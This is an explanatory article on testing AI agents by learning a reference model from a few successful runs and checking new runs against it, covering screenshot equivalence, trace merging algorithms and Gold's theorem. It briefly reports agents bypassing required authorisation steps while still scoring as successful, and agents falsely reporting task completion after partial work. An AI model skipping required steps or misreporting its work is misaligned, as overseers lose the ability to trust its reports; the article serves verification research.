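# Learning a model of correct behaviour from passing runs and checking new runs against it

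## What does it mean to learn correct behaviour from runs that passed?

Learning correct behaviour from passing runs is a method of testing. A tester collects a few recordings of a program doing a task successfully, a learning procedure combines them into one model of the task, and a checker compares each new run with that model. The method suits programs that can do the same task correctly in more than one way, which today are mainly AI agents. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again, so two runs of the same task rarely take exactly the same steps.

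*Learning Correct Behavior from Examples* (Sharma, Mittal and Hu, 2026) explains the method with a computer-use agent, which operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. The task is to open VS Code, a code editor, and search for some text across files. On one run, the agent opens the Start Menu, types "VS Code", launches the program, waits through a loading screen and runs the search. On another run, the program starts faster, no loading screen appears, and the agent gets the same results. Both runs are correct, but a test that replays the first run as a fixed script and requires the same screens in the same order would fail the second.

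Checking only where a run ended, and ignoring its route, may be good enough for a text search, but some tasks also require particular steps along the way. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) point out in *Beyond Task Completion* that an agent which reaches the right end state by bypassing an authorisation step scores the same as one that follows every required step. They had a language model audit the runs of three agents on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service for an airline and a retailer, and found violations in 27% to 78% of the runs that the benchmark had counted as successes. Many of those violations were in what the agent told the customer about prices or policy, which a list of the states a run visited would not reveal. Such a list would reveal a skipped authorisation, which a check of the end state alone would miss.

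It is harder to decide whether a skipped step is a fault than whether the task was completed. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that automated verifiers agreed with human labels less on an agent's process than on its outcome in all three settings compared, and attributes this to process being more subjective to judge. When correct behaviour is learned from passing runs, a step counts as required if every recorded successful run included it.

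### Terms

A *trace* is the recorded sequence of states and actions in one run. A *state* is what the recorder observed at one moment. For a computer-use agent, this is a screenshot. For a coding agent it could be a snapshot of the code, and for a robot it could be a set of sensor readings. An *action* is whatever the agent did between two states, such as a click or a keystroke. In the VS Code task, the open Start Menu is a state and typing "VS Code" is an action. A trace contains only what the recorder captured, so if a window opens and closes between two screenshots, the trace has no state for it.

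A *passing trace* is a trace of a run that someone has labelled successful. Sharma and colleagues work with 2 to 10 of them, and their example has three:

| State | Trace 1 | Trace 2 | Trace 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start Menu | yes | yes | yes |
| Launch | yes | yes | yes |
| Loading Screen | yes | no | yes |
| Main Window | yes | yes | yes |
| Search Dialog | yes | yes | yes |
| Results | yes | yes | yes |

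The *reference model* is the model that the learning procedure builds from the passing traces, and a *milestone* is a state that this model requires. Five of the six states above are milestones. The Loading Screen is optional because Trace 2 does not contain it. The model can require a state that VS Code itself does not. Main Window is a milestone because all three training runs went through it. If VS Code also had a legitimate route to the results that avoided Main Window, these traces would not show it.

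*Coverage* is the share of milestones that a new run matches in the right order. Suppose a run goes straight from Launch to the Search Dialog, skipping the Main Window. It matches four of the five milestones, so its coverage is 80%. Sharma and colleagues typically require 100% coverage, so this run would fail even though it ended on the right screen.

A check of this kind can make two kinds of error. A *false pass* is a failed or incorrect run that the check accepts, and a *false alarm* is a correct run that it rejects. *E-valuator* (2025), which concerns statistical guarantees for verifiers of agents, likewise defines its false alarm rate as the probability of flagging a successful run as unsuccessful.

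This section avoids the more familiar terms "false positive" and "false negative" because the literature uses them in opposite senses. *GAssert* (Terragni, Jahangirova and colleagues, 2021), which presents a tool that repairs checks inside Java programs, uses "false negative" for an incorrect program state in which the check passes. *An Empirical Analysis of Blind Tests* (Baral and Offutt, 2019) uses it for correct behaviour that a test marks as incorrect. The senses differ because "positive" commonly means either that the test passed or that it found a fault. Sharma and colleagues use "false positive" when a test fails for no good reason, while Mittal and Sharma, in *Validating agentic behavior when “correct” isn’t deterministic*, a GitHub blog post about the same method, call this a "false negative". Sharma and colleagues also use "missed bug" for a passing run that the agent itself reported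 as a failure, although such a report is a false alarm and there is no bug.

### From traces to a verdict

The method has four steps.

1. Record. A tester runs the agent on the task several times and keeps the traces of the runs known to be correct.
2. Merge. The learning procedure works out which observations in different traces show the same state, and joins them. The Main Window in Trace 1 and the Main Window in Trace 2 may differ in the time on the clock, but they count as one. Three separate sequences become a single graph, which forks after Launch, with one branch through the Loading Screen and one around it, and closes up again at the Main Window.
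3. Find the milestones. The procedure keeps the states that no path through the graph can avoid. Compiler writers call such states dominators, and the algorithms for finding them come from that field.
4. Check. The checker goes through a new trace looking for the milestones in order and disregards anything extra. The run passes if its coverage is high enough and its last state matches the last state in the model. If it fails, the checker lists the milestones that were missing.

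Nobody specifies that the Main Window matters or that the Loading Screen does not. The tester only labels the training runs, so the model depends heavily on those labels being correct. If the tester wrongly labels as successful a run that reached the Results state without passing through the Main Window, the merged graph gains a path around the Main Window, which then stops being a milestone. The model would then accept runs that skip the Main Window, which it was meant to catch.

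### Where the idea comes from

The parts of the method are old. In 1972 Biermann and Feldman published a way to infer a finite-state machine (a set of states with labelled transitions between them) from samples of its behaviour. Their algorithm treats two states as the same when the same continuations, up to a chosen length, can follow both. In *Discovering Models of Software Processes from Event-Based Data*, Cook and Wolf (1996) place it among techniques that start with a tree of all the sample sequences and then merge its states by some rule.

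Cook and Wolf wanted to find out how software projects actually run, and they used grammar inference to do it. They treat an event in a project, such as a compilation or a design review, as a word, and the stream of events from one execution of the process as a sentence. The model is the grammar that generates such sentences. E. Mark Gold had shown that examples of correct sentences alone are not enough, in general, to identify the right grammar. Cook and Wolf explain that a learner given only correct examples cannot tell when it is generalising too far. Anyone who builds a reference model from passing traces faces the same difficulty, since those traces contain no example of a run that the model ought to reject.

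Software engineers took up a similar idea, called specification mining. In *Mining Specifications*, Ammons, Bodík and Larus (2002) observed that program verification tools need a formal description of correct behaviour, which programmers are reluctant to write. They therefore recorded the calls that working programs made to a library and learned a state machine from them. One of their examples is the protocol for network connections in C, where a server must create a socket, bind it to an address, listen, accept connections and close what it opened. Their sample program has a bug that sometimes leaves the socket open. A trace of a run that avoids the bug still shows the correct protocol, which a verification tool can then use to find the bug.

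Ammons and colleagues used unlabelled traces and relied on the observation that "common behavior is often correct behavior". They weighted each transition by how often it occurred and removed the rare ones, which gives some protection against mistakes in the training data. Three traces of an agent are too few for useful counts, and Sharma and colleagues depend on the labels rather than a frequency filter.

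A third line of work, process mining, applies the idea to business records. In *Process Mining Manifesto*, van der Aalst, Adriansyah and colleagues start from an information system's event log, in which each entry names an activity and the case it belongs to. They describe how to use the log to build a model of how an organisation really handles, say, a compensation claim, which they call discovery. Conformance checking compares a log with an existing model to find deviations, and it corresponds closely to the last step of the method for agents. Business logs have an advantage over screenshots because the information system has already named each activity, so nobody has to decide whether two pictures show the same thing.

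### Why agents revived it

An ordinary automated test of a user interface follows a script, and if the script is sound, a departure from it usually means something is wrong. An agent has no such script. It waits if a window is slow to open and may reach the same dialog through a different menu, so its runs routinely differ from any one recording, mostly in harmless ways.

Some of the alternatives are also unsuitable for agents. One branch of automata learning builds its model by repeatedly querying the system about whether it would accept a given sequence. Sharma and colleagues argue that this is impractical for an agent working on live software, because each query requires a slow and costly run and the procedure may need thousands of them. They say that classifiers trained to tell good runs from bad also need thousands of examples, and that their output doesn't include reasons. It is much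 easier to collect a handful of successful runs.

The older methods lacked an easy way to compare screens. Two screenshots of the same window almost never match in every pixel, and a program that treats them as different states will find nothing to merge. Language models that accept images can now judge whether a difference between two screens matters to the task, and Sharma and colleagues use one when simpler measures of similarity are inconclusive.

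### Other ways of judging a run

The most common alternative is the hand-written assertion, a line of test code that compares a value in the program with the value it should have. An assertion can check internal data that never appears on screen. Sharma and colleagues object that someone has to write each assertion and that assertions cannot handle alternative paths. However, a tester can write an assertion that accepts several outcomes, provided the tester has thought of them all. Testers can also overlook wrong output. Baral and Offutt report a preliminary study of 93 tests that each caused a visible failure in the program's output. In 28 of them, the test still passed because the assertion did not check the part of the output that was wrong. This happened in 9 of the 17 tests written by full-time software testers, though that sample is small.

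Record-and-replay tools need no assertions because they repeat a captured session and compare the result with the recording, but they fail on small differences in timing or rendering. Learning a reference model from a single trace is close to record-and-replay, since every state in the trace becomes a milestone, but the checker still ignores extra states. The choice of trace therefore matters. A model learned only from Trace 1 would reject Trace 2 because it lacks the Loading Screen, but a model learned only from Trace 2 would accept Trace 1.

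The easiest way to check a run is to ask the agent whether it succeeded. Sharma and colleagues use this as their baseline, and in their small case study the learned model judged runs more accurately than the agent did. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) note in *VeriCUA* that an agent may report completion after doing only part of the task. They therefore treat the report as a claim to verify, which can suggest where to look but cannot by itself establish that a requirement was met. Their verifier learns nothing from earlier runs. Once the agent has stopped, the verifier lists the instruction's requirements and inspects the screen, files and databases for evidence on each. In three test environments, it rejected about 80% of the false reports of completion. Reading the files lets it detect faults that a model built from screenshots cannot represent. For example, if an agent edits a document but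 never saves it, the screen may look exactly as it did in the passing runs while the file on disk remains unchanged.

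## When do two observations count as the same state?

Every later step of the method relies on the rule for deciding whether two observations count as the same state. The learning procedure merges two states only if they are equivalent under this rule, so the rule shapes the merged graph and determines which states become milestones. The checker uses the same rule to decide whether a new run reached each milestone and ended on the right screen.

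Exact comparison is too strict, since two screenshots of the same window differ if the clock has changed. The same problem arises with web crawlers, programs that explore a website and map its pages. *A Brief History of Web Crawlers* (Mirtaheri, Dinçtürk et al., 2014) describes an early crawler that treated two pages as the same only if their full contents matched, which its developers acknowledged could produce too many states. A looser rule avoids that problem but may merge screens whose differences matter.

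### Comparing screenshots

Sharma and colleagues start with three numerical measures, which a program can compute quickly. Speed matters because a set of ten 30-state traces contains 40,500 pairs of states from different traces.

A *perceptual hash* is a short code that changes little when an image changes little. A simple version shrinks the screenshot to a grid of 8 by 8 grey cells and records whether each cell is lighter or darker than average. The program then counts how many of these 64 bits differ between two screenshots. On a screen of 1920 by 1080 pixels, each cell covers 240 by 135 pixels, so a new minute on the clock or a one-line error message will rarely change any of the bits.

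The *structural similarity index* (SSIM), which Wang, Bovik, Sheikh and Simoncelli published in 2004, compares two images in small windows. For a window at the same place in both images, the formula is:

SSIM = [(2μ₁μ₂ + c) × (2σ₁₂ + d)] / [(μ₁² + μ₂² + c) × (σ₁² + σ₂² + d)]

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average brightness of the window in each image. The variances σ₁² and σ₂² measure how much the brightness varies within the window, and the covariance σ₁₂ is high when light and dark fall in the same places in both images. The constants c and d prevent division by numbers close to zero. For brightness values from 0 to 255, c and d are usually about 6.5 and 58.5. Identical windows score 1, and the score for the whole image is the average of its window scores.

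Suppose a window is blank white in one screenshot and contains black text covering 8% of its area in the other. The average brightness is similar (255 and about 235), but brightness doesn't vary within the blank window, so σ₁₂ is 0 and the score drops to about 0.01. If windows like this make up 5% of the screen and the rest is identical, the score for the whole screen is still about 0.95. With a threshold of 0.9, an empty results pane and a full one would therefore count as the same state.

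The *pixel change ratio* is the share of pixels that differ. Some harmless changes raise it sharply. For example, if a window opens a few pixels further left, much of its text counts as changed.

The procedure joins two states if all three measures clearly pass preset thresholds, and it sends ambiguous pairs to a language model. If the measures treat two screens as equal despite a small but important change, that change never reaches the language model. For example, "0 results" and "8 results" differ by only one character, as do 14:05 and 14:06.

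Such thresholds have a poor record in web testing. *Fragment-Based Test Generation For Web Apps* (2021) concludes that comparing whole pages against a threshold cannot produce the best model of a web application. In *Neural Embeddings for Web Testing* (2023), Kanaththage, Starace and colleagues tested several methods on pairs of pages from nine web applications. People had labelled each pair as distinct or nearly duplicate. On average, a visual comparison called PDiff found 62% of the near-duplicates, and 28% of the pairs it reported were not near-duplicates. A neural network that used the text and structure of the pages found 98%, and 5% of the pairs it reported were wrong. However, they trained a separate network for each application on 80% of its labelled pairs, and a tester with three traces has no such labels. Each page also belonged to many pairs, so most pages in the test had probably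 appeared in training.

Web testers also use state equivalence for a different purpose. Kanaththage and colleagues count pages as near-duplicates if they share a template and differ only in their data, so the detail pages for Hotel A and Hotel B are one state. That suits a crawler, which gains little from testing the same template twice. But a check on an agent that was supposed to book Hotel A must tell the two pages apart.

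### Asking a language model

In ordinary screenshot testing, a person settles the doubtful cases. As *Beyond Pixel Diffs* (2026) describes, every difference from an approved screenshot goes to a reviewer, who decides whether it is an intended update or a fault. Sharma and colleagues give this job to the language model. Their prompt presents two screenshots side by side and asks whether the differences are "semantically meaningful", with these examples:

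| Not meaningful | Meaningful |
|---|---|
| Window decorations | Errors shown on a form |
| Slight differences in how fonts appear | The data on display |
| A changed timestamp | The controls available to the user |

The model replies with a verdict, a short explanation and a confidence level of high, medium or low.

The prompt does not include the agent's task, which often determines which differences matter. The prompt lists timestamps as unimportant, but if the task is to schedule a meeting for 3 pm, the time on the screen is the result. It also lists different data as meaningful, but a search may correctly return nine results instead of eight because someone added a file. Including the task would give the model a basis for deciding such cases.

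The model also has to detect the difference. *DiffSpot* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models 3,900 pairs of web screenshots, each differing in one visual property of one element, and asked them to list what had changed. The best model found 40.7% of the changes. Many of the changes were to details a checker should ignore, such as line spacing or rounded corners. Missed changes to text are more worrying, and the best result for text changes was 70.3%. A change's size in pixels had almost no correlation with how often the models found it.

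Zhang and colleagues also included 500 identical pairs. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 reported a difference in only 0.4% of these, but one smaller model did so in 24.2%. The 13 models date from 2025 and early 2026, and newer models released since then may do better. Listing every difference is also harder than judging whether two screens are equivalent. Still, the experiment is a reason to try a model on some pairs with known answers before relying on it.

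### Giving states names

Another approach is to give each observation a label and treat observations with the same label as the same state. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) do this with written rules in *Automata from Agent Traces*. Their traces contain messages and tool calls, and the rules turn each one into a label called an *activity symbol*. If a message calls a tool, the symbol is typically the name of the function it calls. Otherwise, the symbol comes from an action tag or a command or, if the message has neither, from the sender's role and the type of content. For the coding agent SWE-agent, Cho and colleagues grouped commands into categories such as search, edit and execute. Across twelve datasets, the number of symbols ranged from 6 to 42.

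The rules are fast and always give the same message the same symbol, but they discard detail. In the customer-service traces, the symbol for a tool call is only the function's name, so cancelling the wrong booking gets the same symbol as cancelling the right one. In one set of desktop traces, the symbols are basic actions such as click and type, so clicking Save and clicking Cancel get the same symbol. The symbols can show that an agent left out a kind of step, but often not that it applied a step to the wrong thing. Someone also has to write rules for each dataset.

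Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, use a language model to create the labels. They studied an agent that tries to break into vulnerable Linux machines, where the observations are free text from a command line. The abstraction has three stages:

1. The language model reads the interactions from all the runs and proposes categories for the actions and for their results.
2. It merges categories that mean the same thing.
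3. It goes through each run and assigns every step an action category and a result category from the shortened list.

In one run, the agent asked which commands it could execute with administrator rights, and the reply revealed a weakness, so the result was labelled EXPLOITABLE_SUDO. A rule based on the command alone would give the same symbol to a reply that revealed nothing. However, labelling by result makes the quality of the states depend on the language model's judgement. The second stage may split one state in two by leaving two names for the same kind of result, or merge too much and put different results in one state. The first stage needs a powerful model, but a smaller one can assign the labels, so labelling more traces takes fairly little compute.

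A program's internal variables can also define its states. *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) records values at each tool call, such as the number of files written and whether the tests passed. A decision tree then sorts each set of values by yes-or-no questions, called predicates, such as "has the agent written any files?" Sets that reach the same end point of the tree count as the same state.

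The learning algorithm chooses the questions that best predict the agent's next tool call. It scores each question by *information gain*, which is how much the answer reduces uncertainty about that call. If half the snapshots precede a read and half precede a write, the uncertainty is one bit, and a question that separates the two groups perfectly removes all of it. Information gain doesn't measure correctness, so if an agent makes the same next call whether or not it has damaged a file, the tree may put both situations in one state.

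Koohestani and colleagues tried their system on a simple file-handling agent, with 1,000 normal traces and 1,000 that contained deliberate anomalies. It detected runs with an abnormal length or an abnormal balance of reads and writes, but raised many false alarms about the balance. They suggest some states were too general. They plan to split such states further, but the prototype does not yet do so.

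### The two errors

Suppose a new run of the VS Code task searches for a misspelt word and ends on an empty results pane. If the checker treats this screen as equivalent to the full results pane in the training traces, the run matches all five milestones and the terminal state, which produces a false pass.

Suppose another run is correct, but the clock in its Main Window shows a different time, so the checker treats the screen as a new state. The run then misses a milestone, and if the coverage threshold is 100%, it fails, which is a false alarm.

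In both cases the model is correct and the mistake happens during checking. A mistake during training can have the opposite effect. If the changed time makes the merging procedure treat the Main Window as two states, some training runs will go through one and some through the other. Neither state lies on every path, so neither becomes a milestone, and the model will accept a run that skips the Main Window.

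Merging distinct states during training can also cause false alarms. Suppose one training run reaches the Search Dialog through a menu and the others through a command list, and the procedure wrongly treats the menu and the list as one state. That state lies on every path, so it becomes a milestone. A correct run that opens the dialog with a keyboard shortcut will fail because it skips that milestone.

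A stricter rule for equivalence makes milestones harder to match, but it may also leave fewer of them, so it doesn't necessarily make the whole check stricter. For exploring websites, *Understanding Automated Web GUI Testing* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that fine distinctions between states suited tools that work systematically through a map of the site, while coarser ones suited tools that learn by trial and error.

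### Why the order of merging can matter

Similarity, unlike equality, is not transitive. If A is similar to B and B is similar to C, A may still not be similar to C. Suppose two screenshots count as the same state if at most 2% of their pixels differ. If A and B differ in 1.5% of their pixels, and B and C differ in a different 1.5%, then A and C differ in 3% and count as different states, even though each counts as the same state as B.

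Liu and colleagues describe a common way of grouping pages. The program compares each new page with a representative of every existing state, assigns it to the most similar one above the threshold, and creates a new state if there is none. If the first screenshot in each state serves as its representative, the same three screenshots can produce three different groupings:

| Order of reading | Resulting states |
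|---|---|
| A, B, C | A and B together, C separate |
| B, A, C | A, B and C together |
| C, B, A | B and C together, A separate |

A procedure that merges traces this way could find different milestones depending on which trace it read first, so the same new run could pass under one model and fail under another.

Mirtaheri and colleagues describe a related fault in an early version of the web crawler Crawljax. That version compared each page only with the previous one, so a series of small changes could lead to a very different page without the crawler recording a new state. A later version compared each page with all the states found so far, which fixed the fault but required more storage and more comparisons. This change does not remove the dependence on order that the table shows.

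A language model that judges screenshots in pairs may accept A with B and B with C but reject A with C, so the result can depend on the order in which the traces are merged. Labels avoid this problem because each observation has only one. Cho and colleagues prove that the order of the traces doesn't affect their model. With pairwise judgments, one precaution is to merge the traces in several orders and inspect any milestone that appears in only some of the results.

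### What a screenshot does not show

Two identical screenshots can also come from different states, as with the document that an agent edits but never saves. The screen may also look the same if the editor saves the file to the wrong folder, and a shopping page may show a confirmation even though the order never reached the database. Better image comparison cannot distinguish these states because the screenshots do not show the difference.

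A later screen sometimes shows whether a file was saved. For example, if a warning about unsaved changes appears when the agent closes the editor, the file had not been saved to disk. Biermann and Feldman's 1972 rule compares what can follow two states, so it could then tell saved from unsaved, but only if the traces continue that far.

Observations can also come from the structure of the interface. A browser represents a page as a tree of elements called the DOM, and many desktop programs provide a similar accessibility tree for screen readers. These trees can include text scrolled out of view and show whether a button is active. Mirtaheri and colleagues describe a crawler that also compared the events each element responds to, so two buttons could count as different even if they looked alike. The DOM is incomplete too, so Imagen, a tool that moves a running web session from one browser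 to another, also has to capture JavaScript functions and event listeners that the DOM does not ordinarily store.

To find out whether a file was saved to disk, the recorder has to check the disk itself. After every step, it could compute a checksum, a short code derived from the file's contents, and store it with the screenshot. For an order or a booking, it could query the database. Sharma and colleagues suggest using database states and the responses of other programs as observations for software without a screen. They leave combining screenshots with the DOM, accessibility trees or network traffic to future work.

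Each new kind of record needs its own rule for equivalence. Some file formats store the time of the last save, so two correct runs can produce files with different checksums. A database may give every order a new number. Comparing these records exactly would split one state into many, as comparing whole pages did for the early crawler. A tester could instead record a single fact, such as whether the saved file contains the new text. But the tester must know in advance which fact matters, and writing that down is much the same work as writing an assertion by hand.

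## How are several traces merged into one model, and what does merging add?

Once a rule has decided which observations match, the training traces are a few sequences that partly overlap, and the learning procedure has to combine them. Most procedures begin with a *prefix tree*, in which traces share a branch for as long as they begin the same way. Suppose a coding agent has completed the same task twice:

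- edit, test, commit
- edit, test, edit, test, commit

In the second run the first tests failed, so the agent edited the code and tested it again. Both traces begin with edit and test, so the tree has a single branch up to that point. It then forks, with one branch going straight to commit and the other through a second round. The tree has seven states:

| State | Actions so far | Possible next step | Possible next two steps |
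|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | edit | edit, test |
| 1 | edit | test | test, commit; or test, edit |
| 2 | edit, test | commit; or edit | commit, end; or edit, test |
| 3 | edit, test, commit | end | end |
| 4 | edit, test, edit | test | test, commit |
| 5 | edit, test, edit, test | commit | commit, end |
| 6 | edit, test, edit, test, commit | end | end |

Each state is a point between two actions, and the tree distinguishes states only by the actions that led to them. It accepts only the two training traces, so it would reject a correct run that needed three rounds of tests.

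That is too strict for most agents. In 2,000 runs of the coding agent SWE-agent, Cho and colleagues found that 82% followed a unique path, even when commands were grouped into broad categories. A tree built from some of those runs would reject most of the others. The procedure has to merge states on different branches to accept runs that nobody has recorded.

### Merging states with the same future

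Biermann and Feldman's 1972 rule, known as *k-tails*, merges states that have the same possible continuations over the next k steps. The tester chooses k.

With k = 1, the procedure compares the third column of the table. States 1 and 4 can both be followed only by test, so they merge. States 3 and 6 are both ends, so they merge too. The combined state 1/4 has two arrows labelled "test", one to state 2 and one to state 5. This makes the model nondeterministic, meaning that the same action can lead from one state to two others, and a checker would have to track every state the run might be in. Many programs avoid this by *folding*, which means merging the two targets as well. States 2 and 5 therefore become one, although edit could follow only one of them before the merge.

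Four states remain. From the start, edit leads to a state where the next step is test, and after test the agent may either commit or edit again. This model accepts one or more rounds of editing and testing followed by a commit, even though no training trace had three rounds.

With k = 2, the procedure compares states by the last column. State 1 can be followed by "test, edit" and state 4 cannot, so the procedure doesn't merge them. Only the two end states merge, so the loop that appeared with k = 1 is gone and the model accepts only the two training traces.

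The result also depends on where the algorithm starts. The version used here, described in *Automatic Mining of Specifications from Invocation Traces and Method Invariants* (Krka, Brun and Medvidovic, 2014), starts from a prefix tree. *Size and Accuracy in Model Inference* (Busany, Maoz and Yulazari) instead starts from a separate chain for each trace. With separate chains, the loop in this example survives at k = 2, because "edit, test" follows both the start of each trace and the point after the second trace's first test. The loop disappears at k = 3. Two tools described as 2-tails can therefore give different verdicts on the same run.

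A larger k usually also makes the model larger. In Busany and colleagues' example with five traces, the model built with k = 1 accepts runs containing a three-step sequence that occurs in none of the traces. Raising k to 2 excludes these runs but increases the total number of states and transitions from 51 to 69.

Merging never makes the model reject a training trace, whatever the value of k. Each arrow in the tree becomes an arrow between merged states, so the old paths remain and new ones may appear. For a checker that follows a run through the model step by step, merging can therefore remove false alarms and add false passes, but it cannot add false alarms or remove false passes.

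### Merging by appearance or by the last action

K-tails needs to look ahead because the states in its tree have no content of their own to compare. In Sharma and colleagues' method the states are screenshots, so they can be compared directly. The method builds a prefix tree for each passing trace, which is a chain because it holds only one trace, and joins the chains wherever two screens count as equivalent.

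Merging also adds runs that nobody recorded. Suppose one run shows a loading screen before the main window, and another has no loading screen but shows an update notice after the main window. Once the two main windows are merged, the graph also allows a run with both the loading screen and the notice, and a run with neither. Both new runs are probably fine, since slow loading has nothing to do with updates.

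Sharma and colleagues' pseudocode shows the whole merge as a single call, so it is unclear whether two visits to the same screen within one run should also be joined. Joining them adds a loop to the graph, which a run may follow any number of times.

Cho and colleagues use rules to give messages and tool calls short labels, called activity symbols. After building the tree, they merge all states reached by the same symbol. For the two coding traces, this gives one state for "just edited", one for "just tested", one for "just committed" and one for the start. The arrows are the pairs of consecutive actions in the traces: edit then test, test then commit, and test then edit. The result has the same loop as k-tails with k = 1. In process mining, this kind of model is called a directly-follows graph.

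The rule needs no setting such as k, and the model always has one more state than there are different symbols. Cho and colleagues let a run end in any state, so their model would also accept a run that stopped after the first edit. A checker that requires runs to reach commit has to test the ending separately. They also delete any transition that occurred only once in the whole training set, unless it is the only way out of its state. This removes oddities from thousands of traces, but with two traces it would delete the return from test to edit, so the examples here leave out this step.

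### When merging accepts too much

Now take two traces from an agent that handles customers' requests:

- request refund, approve, pay
- request quote, approve, send

Last-activity merging joins the two states that follow approve, because the same symbol leads to both. Pay and send can then each follow approve, whatever the customer asked for. The model accepts "request quote, approve, pay", in which a customer asks for a quote and the company pays them. It also accepts a refund request that ends with a quote. This is *over-generalisation*, which means accepting incorrect runs that no training trace contained.

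K-tails with k = 1 makes the same mistake in a different way. Only approve can follow "request refund" or "request quote", so the algorithm merges the states after those two requests, and folding then merges the states after approve. With k = 2, the states stay separate because "approve, pay" follows one and "approve, send" follows the other.

So k = 2 gives the right answer for the refund and the wrong one for the code, where it rejects a third round of tests. With k = 1, the results are reversed. Nothing in the traces shows which value is right. In both cases, two histories led to similar situations, and choosing k means guessing whether the difference between them still matters. A person can tell that it matters for a refund from knowing what refunds are.

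One remedy is to make the states more specific. If the symbols were "approve refund" and "approve quote", or if the approval screen showed what the customer had asked for, the two states would not match and the faulty run would fail. But more specific labels also prevent some useful merges. If "edit, first attempt" and "edit, second attempt" were separate symbols, the loop in the coding example would disappear.

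Another remedy is to look further ahead only for certain actions. Busany and colleagues generalise k-tails so that each action can have its own k. With k = 2 for pay and k = 1 for everything else, the algorithm excludes "request quote, approve, pay" and still allows any number of edit-test rounds. In their example, raising k for one event removed the unwanted sequence and increased the model's size only from 51 to 52. The tester has to know beforehand which actions are sensitive. This is often realistic, since payments and deletions are easy to list, but it brings back some of the manual work that learning from traces was meant to avoid.

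### Using failed runs

A more general way to guard against over-generalisation is to supply *negative examples*, which are sequences the model must reject. The RPNI and EDSM algorithms both rely on them. *FlexFringe* (Verwer and Hammerschmidt, 2022) explains that such algorithms start from a prefix tree and allow a merge only if the resulting model still accepts every positive example and rejects every negative one. RPNI tries merges in a fixed order, beginning near the root. EDSM scores the possible merges by the evidence for them and makes the highest-scoring one first.

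Suppose the tester adds a failed run, "edit, commit", in which the agent never ran the tests. Merging the state after edit with the state after test would let commit follow edit directly, and the model would accept the failed run. The negative example therefore blocks that merge. Without negative examples, nothing blocks any merge, and both algorithms can reduce the tree to one state with an arrow back to itself for every action. That model accepts the three actions in any order, including a commit with no edit or test.

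A tester who has passing runs of an agent often has some failed ones too, which can serve as negative examples. But each one rules out only the merges that would make the model accept it, and many different mistakes are possible. A failed run also doesn't help if the recorded sequence doesn't show the mistake. If the agent edited the wrong file, the trace may still read "edit, test, commit", which is identical to a passing trace, so no model can reject it and still accept the passing one.

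### Using frequencies

*Alergia* needs no negative examples and instead uses how often each action follows each state. If two states are really the same, the same actions should follow them about equally often. Suppose the traces visit one state m times and another n times, and a certain action follows in a share p of the first visits and a share q of the second. Alergia allows the merge only if, for every action,

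|p − q| < √(½ ln(2/α)) × (1/√m + 1/√n)

The constant α controls how strict the test is. The same test applies to every pair of states that folding would merge.

With α = 0.05 and 1,000 visits to each state, the bound on the right-hand side is about 0.09. If commit follows one state 60% of the time and the other 40%, the difference of 0.2 exceeds the bound and the states stay separate. Below eight visits to each state, the bound exceeds 1. Two shares can't differ by more than 1, so no difference can prevent a merge. Alergia would therefore merge everything in the two coding traces into a single state. The rule works well on thousands of traces but gives a useless model when a tester has only a few.

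Verwer and Hammerschmidt describe the same weakness in Alergia, which they say will nearly always merge states that the traces rarely visit. Their software can exclude such states from the candidates for merging. With two traces, this would exclude nearly all states and leave the tree as it was.

Frequencies show whether two states lead to similar behaviour, which helps in finding the structure of a process. They don't show whether a quote should lead to a payment, because a rare route can be correct and a common one can be wrong.

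### What Gold's theorem rules out

Gold's 1967 result about positive examples concerns *languages*, which are sets of sequences over a finite set of symbols. Here the language would be the set of all correct traces. A *text* for a language is an endless list that contains every sequence in the language at least once, in any order, and nothing else. After each item in the text, the learner guesses a language. It *identifies* a language *in the limit* if, on every text for that language, its guess eventually becomes correct and never changes again.

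Gold's theorem states that no learner can identify in the limit, from texts, every language in a class that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite one.

The languages that finite-state machines can accept are such a class, so no procedure can learn all of them from positive examples alone. The coding example shows why. Let L₁ contain only the trace with one edit-test round, L₂ the traces with one or two rounds, L₃ those with up to three, and so on, and let L∞ contain the traces with any number of rounds. Suppose some learner could identify all of these languages. We show it the one-round trace repeatedly until it guesses L₁, as it eventually must, then add the two-round trace until it guesses L₂, then the three-round trace, and so on forever. The full list contains every number of rounds, so it is a text for L∞. But the learner keeps changing its guess and never settles on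 L∞, which contradicts the assumption.

A learner that generalises to "any number of rounds" will be wrong if the true limit is three, and no further correct trace will reveal the mistake. But never generalising will also be wrong if there is no limit.

The theorem concerns classes of languages, and narrower classes can still be learnable. If every possible correct language is finite, a prefix tree that accepts exactly the traces seen so far will eventually be right. If correctness depends only on which action may directly follow which, last-activity merging will find the right model once every permitted pair has appeared. The theorem also defines learning as reaching exactly the right answer on every possible text, so it does not imply that a learned model must make many errors on the runs an agent actually produces, and it can't be used to predict how good a model built from three traces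 will be.

Cho and colleagues avoid Gold's theorem by setting a more modest goal, which is to recover the observed pairs of consecutive actions and not the process that generated them. They write that agents' small sets of symbols make the problem tractable. A small set does keep their models small, but it does not avoid the theorem, which holds even with a single symbol.

People have often drawn broader conclusions from the theorem. In the study of language, it became part of an argument that children must be born with some knowledge of grammar, because they hear correct sentences but are rarely corrected. Johnson (2004) notes that people disagree about what the theorem shows.

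### Why the choice of rule cannot be neutral

Any finite set of passing traces fits many models. The prefix tree fits, and so does the one-state model that accepts everything, along with countless models in between. The traces cannot choose among them, because each accepts all the traces. The choice has to come from the merging rule, which amounts to an assumption about the task:

| Rule | Assumption |
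|---|---|
| Prefix tree, no merging | Only recorded runs are correct |
| K-tails | States that agree on the next k steps are the same |
| Last-activity merging | Only the last action affects what may come next |
| Merging equivalent screens | How the agent reached a screen does not affect what may come next |

Without negative examples, the simplest model that fits the traces is always the one that accepts everything, so a learner that prefers simple models still needs a reason to stop merging earlier. Some of the rules in Verwer and Hammerschmidt's software stop merging when a smaller model would make the training traces too improbable. That is also a reasonable assumption, but estimating the probabilities requires many traces.

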